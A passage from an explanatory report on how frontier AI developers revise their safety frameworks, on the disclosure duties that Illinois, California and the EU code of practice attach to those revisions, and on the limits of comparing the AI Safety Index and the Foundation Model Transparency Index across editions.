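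Google DeepMind's published changes have mostly added to its framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It also extended oversight to models Google uses internally, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes two main changes in version 3.1, from April 2026. "Tracked" capability levels now trigger action before a model reaches a critical level, and Google must protect models with misuse risks against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own standard covers.

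Adding levels may not add protection, because a tracked level requires a "proportionate" response, and two auditors could easily disagree about what is proportionate. An auditor would learn more by picking a model that reached a tracked level and asking what Google did that it wouldn't have done under version 3.0.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

In Illinois, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. California has had the same rule since January 2026. The Illinois law, which largely follows California's and New York's, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier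 AI Safety Law* (2026).

These rules make revisions visible, but they don't prevent a company from lowering its standards. The developer in the invented example could adopt the six-month interval on July 1, rely on it immediately, and publish it on July 31, explaining that competitors test less often. No official has to approve that explanation. The company could also decide that the change wasn't material and publish nothing until someone objected. The dated versions would still show which promise applied when it missed the April test.

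The duty to publish also applies only to the framework that a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic covers California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law and the EU's rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A developer could weaken one of those extra practices without changing its legal document. The auditor should therefore compare the two documents and report any promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

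The EU goes further in that a regulator sees the changes quickly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A signatory whose models pose "systemic" risks must assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that it has stopped following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must cover both adherence, which corresponds to the second audit question, and adequacy, which comes close to the third. When the company changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business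 days of confirming it. A developer that confirmed a change on Wednesday, July 1 would have until July 8, more than three weeks before the Illinois deadline.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines up to the same limit as for high-risk systems. It has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them when a developer weakens its framework. The code doesn't forbid weakening a framework, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve a revision before a company adopts it.

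The code may already have influenced which risks companies cover. It names four risks for every signatory, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes harmful manipulation among its four risk categories, a year after the company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. Harmful manipulation and persuasion aren't exactly the same, and listing a risk doesn't mean a company tests for it. But a company finds it harder to drop a risk that a regulator expects it to list.

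### What scorecards can show across editions

The AI Safety Index is one of two outside scorecards that compare developers repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes it about twice a year. The institute collects public evidence and asks companies for information, and expert reviewers grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The summer 2026 edition covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

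Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 8, 2025. Between the two editions, the company gave up its promise to pause, but its overall score fell by only 0.01, so a reader who followed only the overall grade would have missed the change. The reviewers may have thought that the new Risk Reports made up for the loss, or averaging over six areas may have hidden a large change in one of them.

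Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's improvement could have pushed xAI down one place even if xAI hadn't changed. Mistral was new to the list but came last, so its arrival can't explain xAI's fall. The report's written findings are often more useful than the ranks. For example, it says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, which readers can check against the companies' old and new policies.

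Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers choose the safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a reason to doubt comparisons between Mistral and Anthropic, but much less of a reason to doubt comparisons of Mistral's own results from one year to the next. The institute also isn't neutral, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. The index ranks Anthropic first, but with only a C+, so the ranking doesn't contradict the statement.

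The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures disclosure instead of safety. It awards a point for each of 100 indicators a company meets, such as revealing where its training data came from or how much computation it used. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

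Some of that fall may not be due to companies disclosing less. For the third edition, the researchers changed the indicators, adding new ones on subjects such as data collection and monitoring, and graded several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Suppose a company met 60 of the old 100 indicators, and the researchers replace 40 of them, including 30 it had met, with 40 harder ones, of which it meets 10. If it still publishes everything it did before, it meets the same 30 of the 60 unchanged indicators, but its total score drops from 60 to 40.

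A scorecard's publisher can separate the two effects with the same method that evaluators need when they change a test. It can report a second score that uses only the unchanged indicators and the companies present in both editions. If the index relies on expert judgement, the publisher can also ask the new reviewers to grade some of the previous edition's evidence without telling them the old grades. If they grade it lower than their predecessors did, the reviewers have become stricter, and a company whose grade fell may not have changed.
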